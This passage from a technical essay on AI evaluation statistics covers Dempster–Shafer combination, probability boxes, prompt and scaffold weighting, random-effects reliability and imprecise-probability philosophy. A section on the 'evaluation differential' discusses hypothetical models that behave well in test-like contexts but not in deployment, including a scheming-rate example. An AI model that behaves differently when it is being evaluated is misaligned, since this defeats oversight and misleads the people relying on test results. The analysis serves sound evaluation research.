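Ferson and colleagues hold that the weights in a mixture should be the frequencies with which different conditions occur, not the credibility of different sources. The survey masses meet this standard because they are shares of deployments. Chen and Ferson (2025), in *Imprecise uncertainty management with uncertain numbers to facilitate trustworthy computations*, build a structure from experts' intervals and use each expert's credibility as the mass. Both constructions produce the same kind of mathematical object, but averaging over deployments makes sense only when the masses are frequencies, so anyone who publishes masses should say whether they represent frequency or credibility.

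### Converting to a probability box

For a Dempster–Shafer structure, the lower and upper curves of the p-box are the belief and plausibility that the score is at most $x$. In the invented example, the share scoring at most $x$ is 0 for $x$ below 42%, between 0 and 0.5 from 42% up to 55%, between 0.8 and 1 from 55% up to 66%, and 1 from 66% onward.

As with the box over scaffolds, the p-box preserves the bounds for any single threshold and for the average. Converting it back to a Dempster–Shafer structure shows what it loses. Ferson and colleagues do this by drawing a horizontal line from each corner of one curve across to the other, which cuts the box into rectangles. The width of each rectangle becomes an interval, and its height becomes the mass. In the example, this gives a mass of 0.5 on the interval from 42% to 55%, 0.3 on exactly 55%, and 0.2 on the interval from 55% to 66%.

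That describes a different survey, in which half of the deployments use A or B, 30% definitely use B, and 20% use B or C. At least 50% of deployments use B in the original survey, but the lower bound in the reconstruction is only 30%. Under the earlier monitoring rule for scores between 50% and 60%, the share of affected deployments is between 0.5 and 1 based on the original records, but between 0.3 and 1 based on the p-box.

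The p-box also omits gaps in a set. If the regulator learned that the companies that never replied use A or C but not B, the plausible share using B would fall from 1 to 0.8. The p-box would not change, because the lowest and highest possible scores for those companies would still be 42% and 66%.

### Combining two sources with Dempster's rule

So far, the masses have come from one survey. Dempster also proposed a rule for combining evidence from several sources, and most of the controversy about the theory concerns this rule. If two sources give mass functions $m_1$ and $m_2$, the combined mass on a non-empty set $S$ is

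$$m_{12}(S) = \frac{1}{1-K} \sum_{S_1 \cap S_2 = S} m_1(S_1)\, m_2(S_2), \qquad K = \sum_{S_1 \cap S_2 = \emptyset} m_1(S_1)\, m_2(S_2).$$

*Generalizing the Dempster-Shafer Theory to Fuzzy Sets* (2013) breaks Dempster's rule into three steps. The analyst first finds which answers are compatible with both sources, then multiplies the probabilities, assuming the sources are independent. Finally, the analyst discards the mass on contradictions, $K$, and scales up the rest to sum to 1.

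Suppose that two laboratories each report that the model can exceed 60% with scaffold C. The regulator gives each report a mass of 0.6 in favour of the claim and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. The 0.4 isn't evidence against the claim. It is the chance that something was wrong with the test, in which case the result would tell the regulator nothing. The reports don't contradict each other, so $K$ is 0. The only combination that leaves the claim unsupported is the one where both tests were faulty, and the combined belief is

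$$1 - 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.84.$$

*A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (Shafer, 2016) traces this calculation to the seventeenth-century bishop George Hooper, who used it for independent witnesses to the same event. The calculation makes sense when the witnesses might be unreliable for unrelated reasons. But if both laboratories used the same tasks, a fault in the tasks would spoil both results.

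To allow for this, the regulator can separate the shared doubt from the individual ones. Say that the 0.6 came from a 0.75 chance that the tasks are sound and a 0.8 chance that a given laboratory ran them properly. The claim has support if the tasks are sound and at least one laboratory made no mistake, so the belief should be

$$0.75 \times (1 - 0.2 \times 0.2) = 0.72.$$

Reports from more laboratories using the same tasks could never raise the belief above 0.75. The same problem arises if the laboratories share a scaffold and the doubt is about the scaffold, for example whether it gives the model access to the answers. If every possible fault is common to both tests, the second report adds nothing and the belief should stay at 0.6. Dempster's rule would still give 0.84, and for five write-ups of a single test run it would give 0.99.

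Shafer says that Dempster's rule is appropriate only if the uncertainties in the bodies of evidence are distinct, and that the list of possibilities must be detailed enough to separate them. The calculation with 0.75 and 0.8 is an attempt to do so, but this can be hard in practice. *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013) reports a common criticism that people cannot easily tell when evidence is independent, or even what independence means here. Statistical independence may not be enough, because whether the rule can combine the observations also depends on how the evidence is represented. Walley (1987), in *Belief Function Representations of Statistical Evidence*, worked out which representations allow it.

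The usage survey is a good test of Dempster's rule because the regulator can check the result against individual deployments. If a second survey of the same deployments found the same three masses, the rule would raise the share that definitely uses B from 50% to 75% and narrow the bounds on the average score to 51.8% and 55.4%. That would be right if the gaps in the two surveys were unrelated, so that the second often identified the scaffold where the first had not. If the same companies ignored both surveys and the others repeated their answers, the second survey would add no information, and the bounds should stay at 48.5% and 57.2%. The regulator can avoid both assumptions by matching the surveys company by company and keeping only the scaffolds that both allow, which gives the correct masses if the answers are accurate.

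This matching is close to the condition that Zadeh and Ralescu propose must hold before evidence can be combined. They require a common table in which the two sources' entries overlap for every individual. Suppose that one register has two thirds of deployments using A and one third using B, while another has the proportions reversed. At least a third of the deployments must then have contradictory entries, so no such table exists. Dempster's rule would still discard five ninths of the mass and give an even split. In *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Yen (2013) offers a different model that treats masses as conditional distributions, and there this restriction does not affect the rule.

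### Near-total conflict

Lotfi Zadeh's best-known objection concerns two sources that almost completely disagree. Ferson and colleagues give a version with three alternatives, which can stand for scaffolds A, B and C. Two investigators want to know which scaffold was running during an incident. One assigns 0.999 to A and 0.001 to B. The other assigns 0.999 to C and 0.001 to B. Both think B very unlikely, but it is the only scaffold that neither has ruled out. The products for all the other pairs sum to $K$ = 0.999999, and rescaling the remaining 0.000001 to 1 gives B a belief of 1.

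One reply is that the inputs are at fault. The first investigator declared C impossible by giving it no mass and leaving none uncommitted, and the second did the same to A. If both are entirely reliable, B is the only answer left. But a regulator who has seen them contradict each other should doubt that both are entirely reliable. Milan Daniel lists the reliability and independence of sources among the aspects of belief combination that people often misunderstand.

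A small allowance for error removes the strange result. If each investigator takes 0.01 from the favoured scaffold and leaves it uncommitted, Dempster's rule gives A and C about 0.497 each and B about 0.001. This is a good defence of the rule when people use it carefully. But it also means that a reporter's belief in B can be 1 or 0.001, depending on whether the inputs include a one-percent doubt that many people would round away.

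Ronald Yager's version of the rule moves the conflicting mass to the set of all possibilities instead of discarding it, so the investigators' disagreement leaves the regulator knowing almost nothing. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade replaced intersections with unions. Their rule puts 0.998 on "A or C", which is what most people would conclude from two confident investigators if only one of them can be right. But it lowers belief when sources agree. If two laboratories each support a claim with 0.6, the combined belief is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, because the claim counts as supported only when both tests were sound.

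| Method | Two laboratories, 0.6 each | Conflicting investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.84 on the claim | 1 on B |
| Yager | 0.84 on the claim | 0.999999 uncommitted |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.36 on the claim | 0.998 on "A or C" |
| Equal mixture | 0.60 on the claim | about 0.5 each on A and C, 0.001 on B |

Ferson and colleagues describe all four and would use the mixture only where disagreement reflects real variability. That rules out the mixture for the incident, which involved one scaffold. It would suit two surveys that covered different halves of the market, since both could be right.

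### Using masses without the rule

Reporters can still use mass functions despite these problems. *Two Theories of Probability* presents Dempster–Shafer theory as two separate tools, one for judging a single item of evidence and one for combining distinct, independent items. The bounds of 48.5% and 57.2% use only the survey and arithmetic, so a reader who rejects Dempster's rule can still accept them. A reporter with several sources can publish each set of masses separately and explain what the sources share.

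A simpler form is often enough. Readers who care only about the average need just the interval from 48.5% to 57.2% and a sentence on how the survey produced it. If they also care about different thresholds, a p-box gives the same answers as the masses. For three scaffolds, the full structure reduces to the constraints that at least half of the deployments use B and at most a fifth use C. A set of usage shares is compatible with the survey if and only if it satisfies both.

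Because the masses refer to scaffolds rather than scores, they are more useful when someone will apply the same usage records to another test. On the invented second test suite from the discussion of p-boxes, where A and C swap scores, the survey data give bounds of 52.4% and 60.5% for the average over deployments. Someone with only the bounds for each suite could conclude only that the average over both suites is between 50.5% and 58.9%. With the masses, the regulator can first average the two suites for each scaffold, which gives 54%, 55% and 54%, and the bounds narrow to 54.5% and 55%.

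## Weighting prompts and scaffolds with one distribution

Suppose that the silent companies in the invented survey finally reply, and that complete records show 25% of deployments using A, 60% using B and 15% using C. The average score over deployments is then

$$0.25 \times 42 + 0.60 \times 55 + 0.15 \times 66 = 53.4,$$

and nobody needs bounds for it. This is the mean of a mixture, the single distribution that results from giving each configuration a weight and averaging. With weights this well established, few people would object. The dispute is about what to do when the evaluator has to estimate or assume them.

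The case for using weights is strong even then. A range gives a scaffold that almost nobody uses as much influence as one that almost everybody uses. If 98% of deployments used B and 1% each used A and C, the average would be 55%, but the range would still be 42% to 66%. An evaluator who roughly knew the shares and published only the range would leave out the most useful thing they knew. Weights are also hard to avoid, because someone has to decide which configurations the range covers. Leaving out a clumsy fourth scaffold because nobody would run it gives it a weight of zero, which is a stronger judgement than giving it a small weight.

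Testing more configurations makes the average score more precise but widens the range of scores. Suppose the true scores of different prompts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points. Increasing the number of randomly chosen prompts from 20 to 100 reduces the standard error of the average from 0.7 points to 0.3, but increases the expected gap between the best and worst prompt from 11 points to 15.

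Rough weights are also often good enough for a decision. In the invented example, the average reaches 60% only if at least 45% of the work goes through C, and that minimum is higher if anyone uses A. A regulator who is confident that C's share is well below 45% doesn't need to decide whether it is 10% or 20%.

Weighting prompts and scaffolds with one distribution assumes that the weights have a sound basis. An evaluator can get them from usage records, random sampling, or a statistical model that treats the tested configurations as draws from a population.

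### Recorded usage

The records don't have to be large. If the regulator had found the same shares in a random sample of 100 deployments, the sampling of deployments would give the average a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 42^2 + 0.60 \times 55^2 + 0.15 \times 66^2 - 53.4^2}{100}} = 0.76$$

points. The test itself, with 200 tasks per scaffold, contributes between 2.3 and 3.5 points, depending on how strongly the three scaffolds' results on the shared tasks correlate. More tasks would therefore help more than more records.

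A bigger worry is that the records cover only past use, and a new scaffold may become popular within months. The average also assumes that all the scaffolds receive the same kind of work. If companies with the hardest problems tend to choose C, its 66% on the standard tasks overstates how well it does on the work it is used for. To correct for this, the evaluator would need a usage share and a score for each combination of scaffold and kind of task, but the usage weights in HIP-LLM cover only kinds of task.

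### Random sampling from a pool of prompts

People can phrase a request in practically unlimited ways, so records of past wordings are hard to turn into weights. An evaluator can instead define a pool of prompt templates (fixed wordings into which each question is inserted) and draw from it at random, so that every template has a known chance of selection. These chances serve as the weights, and they need no further justification if the pool is the one the reader cares about.

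In 2023, Sclar and colleagues suggested reporting the range of scores between the worst and best prompt formats. Mizrahi and colleagues proposed summary statistics such as the average over many templates. Both approaches require running every template on every question, which takes a lot of compute. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates the whole distribution of scores from a small share of the template-question combinations.

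With $I$ templates and $J$ questions, let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers question $j$ correctly with template $i$, and 0 otherwise. The score for a template and the distribution of scores are

$$S_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} Y_{ij}, \qquad F(x) = \frac{\text{number of templates with } S_i \le x}{I}.$$

Every template has the weight $1/I$. PromptEval runs a balanced selection of combinations and fits the model

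$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ describes how well the template works and $\beta_j$ how hard the question is. It fills in the missing answers with the fitted probabilities, averages the real and predicted answers for each template, and puts the resulting scores in order. More elaborate versions predict $\theta_i$ from the template's text, so that results for one template also inform the estimates for similar ones.

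PromptEval greatly reduces the number of runs needed. For BIG-bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, Maia Polo and colleagues had 136 to 188 templates and 100 questions per task. With 200 runs, each template gets only one or two answers. Averaging those directly would score every template 0%, 50% or 100% and make the distribution far too wide. PromptEval did much better with the same number of runs, especially near the median, though the extreme percentiles usually needed more. On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues could accurately estimate percentiles over 100 templates with only as many runs as two ordinary single-template evaluations.

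One objection is that the fitted model has no interaction between templates and questions, so a template that helps on one question must help on all of them. Sadrieh found that such interactions account for more than half of the variability on individual examples. The proof that PromptEval's estimates converge on the truth assumes that the fitted model is correct. But the experimental results don't depend on that assumption, because the researchers compared the estimates with complete data from running every template on every question.

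Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 95th percentile as the score an expert prompt engineer could get, and the 5th as the score a user who knows little about prompting would get. This goes beyond what the method can establish. The percentiles describe templates rather than people, and the MMLU templates came from a procedure that varies formatting, such as dashes and colons. An expert would also rewrite a prompt instead of choosing one from a list. The paper leaves open how to choose the pool of templates, and the equal weights are only as good as that choice. If half of the templates are near copies of one another, their style gets half of the weight.

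Average scores on MMLU also depend on what is averaged. For most of the 15 models tested, scores under the best and worst templates differed by about 10 points within a typical subject, but by much less when averaged over all 57 subjects. The best templates varied by model.

Random sampling can also support a statement about bad prompts, without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. If an evaluator draws 59 templates from a large pool, the chance that at least one is among the worst 5% is

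$$1 - 0.95^{59} = 0.95.$$

Ignoring measurement error, the evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the pool scores below the lowest observed score. The evaluator can't make the same kind of claim about scaffolds A, B and C, because nobody drew them at random.

### Scaffolds as draws from a population

When there is no pool to sample from, statisticians often use a random-effects model, which treats the tested conditions as if they were draws from a population and estimates how much that population varies. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes using such models in defence testing, where a system performs differently from day to day. A random effect for the day lets testers generalise beyond the few days they tested on. This generalisation is convincing as long as nobody chose the days for their likely effect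 on the results.

The UK's AI Security Institute brought this approach to AI testing with HiBayES (2025), a framework for analysing nested data. Repeated attempts are grouped by question, and questions by subject area. Several models are usually tested on the same questions. HiBayES fits all these levels together, so each estimate can use information from the others, which is particularly useful for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

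In the invented example, the simplest such model says that each scaffold's true score is the population average plus a random deviation. The three scores average 54.3%, and after removing sampling error their standard deviation is 11.5 points, or a variance of about 132. The estimate for a scaffold moves towards the average by the fraction

$$\frac{SE^2}{SE^2 + 132},$$

where $SE$ is the standard error of its score in points. With 200 tasks this is about 8%, so A's estimate rises only from 42% to 43%. With 20 tasks per scaffold and the same scores and spread, it would be nearly half, and the estimates for A and C would be about 48% and 60%. This is sensible if the scaffolds resemble draws from one population, since the extreme scores in a small test are partly luck.

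Official guidance followed in February 2026, when NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report uses generalised linear mixed models to estimate the difficulty of each question and divide the variation in results among its sources. These models combine random effects with an equation suited to outcomes such as success and failure. According to a summary by Future Ethics, the report recommends that evaluators state which statistical model they use and what it assumes, and it describes mixed models as one promising approach. The summary mentions variation between questions and between repeated trials, which random effects handle well because a benchmark can contain hundreds of questions and an evaluator can repeat trials at will.

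Estimating a population average from only three scaffolds is much harder. If A, B and C were random draws, their average would have a standard error of $12.0/\sqrt{3}$, or 6.9 points. But the evaluator has to estimate the spread from the same three numbers. Student's t-distribution accounts for this by replacing the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 4.30, which gives a 95% interval for the population average of 24% to 84%. The interval for the score of one further scaffold covers the whole scale from 0% to 100%. If the evaluator knew that the standard deviation was 12 points, the interval for the population average would shrink to between 41% and 68%. With so few scaffolds, much of the extra precision in any interval narrower than the t-based one comes from what the analyst assumes about the spread.

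### Separating models from scaffolds

Hardy and colleagues applied random effects to a real leaderboard, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds across nine benchmarks. For each benchmark, their model writes the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) as a sum:

$$\text{overall level} + \text{task} + \text{model} + \text{scaffold} + \text{task–model} + \text{task–scaffold} + \text{model–scaffold}.$$

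The paired terms describe how well two things suit each other. Each term after the first has its own variance, and the remaining randomness in a single result has a fixed variance on this scale.

The earlier formula for the reliability of model rankings uses the variance $L$ of the lasting differences between models, the task–model variance $P$, the model–scaffold variance $Q$ and the remainder $U$. With $k$ scaffolds, as the number of tasks $n$ grows without limit, the reliability approaches a ceiling of

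$$R_\infty = \frac{L}{L + Q/k}.$$

Neither formula includes the general difficulty of a task or the general quality of a scaffold, because these raise or lower every model's score under the same conditions and leave the models' order unchanged.

Someone choosing a complete system wants the benefit of a good match between model and scaffold to count in its favour. If $S$ is the variance between scaffolds and $T$ the task–scaffold variance, the reliability for ranking systems is

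$$R_{\text{system}} = \frac{L + S + Q}{L + S + Q + (P + T + U)/n}.$$

Here $Q$ is part of what the ranking should detect, and every source of error shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The median estimates for the nine benchmarks are:

| Benchmark | Scaffolds | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
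| SciCode | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

The reliability for ranking models runs from 0.148 to 0.841, and unlimited tasks would add at most 0.097, on τ-bench Airline. More scaffolds would help more. Rearranging the ceiling gives the ratio

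$$\frac{Q}{L} = k\left(\frac{1}{R_\infty} - 1\right),$$

which is about 4.2 for GAIA. Taken at face value, that means an evaluator would need about 13 scaffolds to raise the ceiling to 0.75, and the same calculation gives about 33 for Online-Mind2Web.

Hardy and colleagues also estimate how well two scaffolds chosen at random would agree on the order of the models. This inter-scaffold reliability is

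$$\frac{L + P/n}{L + P/n + Q + U/n}.$$

It ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947). The intervals don't overlap, which is good evidence that scaffolds disagree much more on some benchmarks than on others, but the interval for Online-Mind2Web is too wide to say how much they disagree there.

### What two or three scaffolds can support

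The table looks more precise than two or three scaffolds per benchmark can justify. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, 13 models make up 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so only one model ran with both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, two models ran with both. On each of these benchmarks, almost all the direct evidence about which models suit which scaffolds therefore comes from one or two models.

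The scaffolds are not a random sample either. Each benchmark pairs a general-purpose scaffold with one or more specialist ones, often developed for that benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on a single benchmark. Treating them as exchangeable ignores whether a scaffold is general-purpose or made for the benchmark, which clearly carries some information about how it will perform. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that scaffolds are selected and call for studies with more scaffolds.

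With so few scaffolds, the Bayesian prior matters a lot. They used their software's default prior for the standard deviation of every group of effects, a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 2.5, restricted to positive values. This prior puts half of its probability above 1.9 on the log-odds scale. With a standard deviation of 1.9, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise a success rate from 50% to 87%. The three scores in the invented example have a standard deviation of only 0.5 on this scale, and the prior gives about a 15% chance to a value that small. Hundreds of tasks would outweigh this prior for the standard deviation of task difficulty, but two scaffolds are too few to outweigh it for the standard deviation between scaffolds.

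Hardy and colleagues fitted the same data in several ways, so a reader can see how much the method matters. The table compares their Bayesian estimates with those from a conventional fit of the same kind of equation, which uses no prior:

| Share of variance | Conventional fit | Bayesian fit |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, scaffold | 3% | 19% |
| AssistantBench, scaffold | 0% | 18% |
| USACO, scaffold | 0% | 9% |
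| GAIA, model–scaffold | 8% | 8% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini, model–scaffold | 4% | 13% |

The Bayesian estimate of the scaffold's share was higher than the conventional one on all nine benchmarks. The lower estimate isn't necessarily right, because the conventional fit often collapses to zero when there are few scaffolds. But the data evidently don't determine the share. Model rankings are less affected, because they depend on the model–scaffold term, which many models can help estimate. The two methods agree on that term for GAIA, where 13 models ran with both scaffolds, and differ threefold for SWE-bench Verified Mini, where only two models did.

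Policy thresholds are more exposed, because a scaffold that raises every model's score can push them all past 60%. Hardy and colleagues define a separate coefficient for absolute scores. If $D$ is the variance in task difficulty, it is

$$\Phi = \frac{L}{L + (D + P)/n + (S + Q)/k + (T + U)/(nk)}.$$

$\Phi$ includes every source of error in the model-ranking formula, plus others, so it can never be higher than the reliability for ranking models. They report values near zero on several benchmarks and conclude that the data can't support reliable absolute scores. The prior may be partly responsible for these low values. For this analysis they modelled successes and failures directly as ones and zeros but kept the prior's scale at 2.5, which is 250 percentage points. The scaffold's estimated share of the variance on GAIA was 47% in this analysis and 4% in a conventional fit of the same equation.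 Putting each set of average shares into the formula gives a $\Phi$ of roughly 0.07 for this analysis and 0.36 for the conventional fit. Both are low, but it's hard to be confident in either.

Results are firmer when every combination of model, scaffold and task is tested. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open-weight models with each of five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. This complete design let them divide up the variation without a prior. Together, the scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance in average scores, and no scaffold was best across all models and tasks. On questions about long patient histories, Gemma4-26B scored 49% with one scaffold and 77% with another. The quarter can't be compared with the shares in the last table, which are shares of the variance in individual results. It also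 applies only to these five scaffolds, and extending it to a sixth would again require assuming exchangeability.

Weights are much better justified for prompts than for scaffolds. An evaluator who samples templates from a known pool sets the probabilities through the sampling procedure, and anyone can check them. Equal weights on a handful of scaffolds picked for convenience are the evaluator's choice, even if the evaluator calls the scaffolds a sample from a population. Usage records can justify weights for scaffolds, but only for an average over the use they cover.

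### What an average conceals

Even with correct weights, an average can hide important differences, as the average change in Gringras's sycophancy results did. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) prove a similar point about a single model in two kinds of context in *The Evaluation Differential*. They define the evaluation differential as the model's average score on some behaviour in test-like contexts minus its average score in contexts that resemble ordinary use.

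Their proof uses two imaginary models and gives each kind of context half the weight. The first model always behaves as desired in test-like contexts and never does in ordinary use. The second behaves as desired half of the time in both. Their average scores are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

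The averages are equal, but the differential is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. Someone who has only the average can't tell the two models apart, however many runs went into it. Changing the weights doesn't help, because if test-like contexts have weight $w$, the first model averages $w$, and so does a model that behaves as desired with probability $w$ everywhere.

Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by the AI Security Institute in which sycophancy scores differed by 24 points depending on whether the user's message was a question. They also give a hypothetical example in which a model schemes in 5% of test runs and a developer claims a rate below 10% in deployment. If the model schemes 20 percentage points more often in deployment than in tests, the deployment rate is 25%. An equal-weight average over the two contexts would be 15%, which is three times the test rate but still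 10 points below the deployment rate.

Publishing the whole distribution of scores, as PromptEval does for prompts, solves only part of the problem. It would distinguish the two models in the proof, because one has scores of 0 and 1 and the other has only scores of one half. But a third model that misbehaves in every test-like context and never in ordinary use would have the same distribution and range of scores as the first, although it is safer to deploy. A reader can tell these two apart only if the evaluator reports which score belongs to which context.

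The same is true of scaffolds. A model that scored 54.3% with each of scaffolds A, B and C would have the same equal-weight average as the model in the invented example, but a company that uses A would get 54.3% from the first model and 42% from the second. An evaluator who has calculated the average already has the three scores and can publish them with it without running more tests.

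## When declining to assign weights is more honest

An evaluator who has neither sampled the scaffolds nor recorded their use can still publish a weighted average, but only by making up the weights. The argument for publishing bounds instead runs as follows:

1. A probability in a public report should rest on evidence about the thing it describes.
2. In the invented example, the evaluator chose scaffolds A, B and C for convenience, and nobody has records of who uses them.
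3. Any weights on A, B and C therefore express the evaluator's own choice.
4. A single average hides that choice, while bounds leave it to the reader.

### Evidence behind a probability

Several philosophers hold that beliefs, too, should be no more precise than the evidence for them. Elga (2010) quotes them in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* before arguing against them. James Joyce thinks someone with incomplete evidence should refrain from precise probabilities altogether rather than spread probability evenly over the possibilities. Peter Walley considers lack of information the most important reason for imprecision. Isaac Levi says a numerical judgement can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" even for someone who has thought very clearly about the evidence.

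The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains the idea with two coins. One has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody has ever tossed the other. A person might give heads a probability of one half for both coins, despite having far more evidence about the first.

If records of 300 deployments show that 100 use each of three scaffolds, the average score weighted by use is 54.3%. An evaluator with no records who assumes equal weights also gets 54.3%, so a reader can't tell from the score alone whether the weights were measured or assumed.

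A Bayesian can reply that the difference appears as soon as new evidence arrives. Suppose both evaluators began by treating every possible set of weights as equally likely, and ten new records all show scaffold C. The average moves from 54.3% to 54.7% for the evaluator with 300 records, and to 63.3% for the one with none. This is a good reply, but it requires the evaluator to publish a distribution over the weights and not just the average.

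Other philosophers, following William James, hold that people may believe something without evidence for it, as long as it is consistent with the evidence they have. This is easier to accept for a private belief than for a published score, because the people who act on the score never agreed to the evaluator's starting assumptions.

### Near-copies and equal weights

Equal weights seem neutral, but they depend on how the evaluator counts. Suppose that the evaluator in the invented example adds two near-copies of C, which differ from it only in some minor setting, and that each also solves 132 of the 200 tasks. The equal-weight average becomes

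$$\frac{42 + 55 + 66 + 66 + 66}{5} = 59.0,$$

up from 54.3, while the range is still 42% to 66%. A third near-copy would raise the average to 60.2%, which is above the policy threshold. The probability that a randomly chosen scaffold has a true rate above 60% goes from 0.35 to 0.59 with two near-copies, but the probability box still gives 0 to 0.96. Two near-copies of A would instead have lowered the average to 49.4%.

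Neither the model nor its users have changed in any of these cases. A random-effects model doesn't avoid the problem, because near-copies aren't independent draws from a population.

The evaluator could merge the copies and go back to 54.3%, but would then need a rule for what counts as a copy. If A and B share most of their code, the evaluator might treat them as one family with a score of 48.5%. Equal weights on the two families would give 57.3%.

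Even the choice of units can change the probabilities that equal weights produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Chandler that a precise probability can't express complete ignorance about a quantity on two scales at once. Suppose an analyst knows only that the success rate in use is between 42% and 66%, and treats every value in between as equally likely. The chance that the rate exceeds 60% is then one quarter. But the analyst could instead use the average number of attempts per success, which is one divided by the success rate and lies between 1.52 and 2.38. If every value on that scale is equally likely, the chance that the success rate exceeds 60% is only 17.5%. Reporting only the bounds avoids this conflict, because they convert directly from one scale to the other.

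### When the average answers a different question

Readers who deploy the model differently need different figures. Even if equal weights were correct, the average would be about 12 points off for anyone who uses only A or only C.

Averaging the scores can also give wrong answers in further calculations. The chance of solving five independent tasks in a row is 1.3% with scaffold A, 5.0% with B and 12.5% with C, so an equal mixture gives 6.3%. A reader with only the average score would calculate $0.543^5$, or 4.7%, which is wrong for each scaffold and for the mixture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for groups of people. Even if everyone in a group thinks that two events are independent, the events can be dependent under the average of their probabilities.

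An average is also the wrong figure for judging the risk from an attacker who can pick the strongest scaffold. If the evaluator adds a poor scaffold D that scores 20%, the equal-weight average falls to 45.8%, but the attacker can still use C. Better usage records wouldn't fix this, because they describe what most people do.

### Bounds also require a judgement

The evaluator still has to choose which scaffolds the bounds cover, so bounds don't remove all arbitrariness. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, raises a similar objection against philosophers who favour imprecise beliefs.

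She uses Elga's example of a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No precise probability seems right for the next object being toothpaste. But if the evidence can't justify choosing exactly 54%, it is hard to see how it could justify choosing the interval from 20% to 80% over a slightly wider one.

Carr considers three answers that a defender of intervals could give. The first is to allow several intervals, but then a defender of precise probabilities could equally allow several numbers. The second is to insist on 0% to 100% whenever the objective chances are unknown, but this would make it impossible to be more confident of one ordinary claim than another. The third is to give the interval vague edges, but Carr thinks this leads back to precise probabilities, held by someone who is uncertain what to believe.

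According to Carr, Walley partly concedes the point. Walley usually treats an interval as an incomplete description of someone's beliefs, and accepts that a complete description would need distinctions as fine as a Bayesian's.

The objection is strong against the claim that evidence requires one particular interval, but weaker against a published range. Here, 42% and 66% are the lowest and highest scores in a named set of tests, so publishing them doesn't require claiming that the evidence makes them the only reasonable limits. A weighted average needs the same list of scaffolds, plus weights.

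The choice of scaffolds does affect a range more than an average, though. Including the poor scaffold D widens the range to 20–66%, whereas giving it a weight of 1% lowers the average by only about a third of a percentage point. Leaving out A narrows the range to 55–66%. Bounds can hide an evaluator's choices as well as an average can, so an evaluator who publishes them should name every scaffold, give its score and explain why it was included.

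### Elga's two bets

Elga's argument against imprecise probabilities is about decisions. Suppose you care only about money and will be offered two bets, one right after the other. The "dry bet" wins $15 if tomorrow is dry and loses $10 if it rains. The "rain bet" wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it is dry. You know about both offers in advance, and your opinion about the weather won't change between them. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so it seems irrational to refuse both.

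Someone with a single probability $p$ of rain will never do so. The expected gains are

$$15 - 25p \quad \text{for the dry bet}, \qquad 25p - 10 \quad \text{for the rain bet}.$$

The dry bet is attractive if $p$ is below 60%, and the rain bet if $p$ is above 40%. Every value of $p$ meets at least one of these conditions.

Now suppose that your probability of rain is the whole interval from 10% to 80%. The expected gain then ranges from −$5 to $12.50 for the dry bet and from −$7.50 to $10 for the rain bet. A rule that lets you accept or refuse either bet, which seems natural here, also lets you refuse both and miss the $5 you would be certain to gain by accepting both.

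Elga considers several possible solutions. You could bet according to the midpoint of the interval, 45%, but it is odd for evidence that doesn't justify a precise probability to justify precise betting odds. You could plan to take the rain bet if you refuse the dry one, or judge the two choices as a sequence, but in Elga's view, this makes the rain bet's acceptability depend on an earlier offer that doesn't affect its consequences. He concludes that perfectly rational people have precise probabilities.

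Levi accepts that refusing both bets can be rational. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend a cautious rule that maximises the lowest expected gain. Someone who follows this rule and plans ahead takes both bets, because together they guarantee $5 and either alone has a negative lowest expected gain.

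The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Elga has since acknowledged that a rule of this kind forbids refusing both bets, though Bradley and Steele point out that the rule gives counterintuitive results in other problems. Elga's original claim that no rule could work was therefore too strong, but there is still no agreement on which rule to use.

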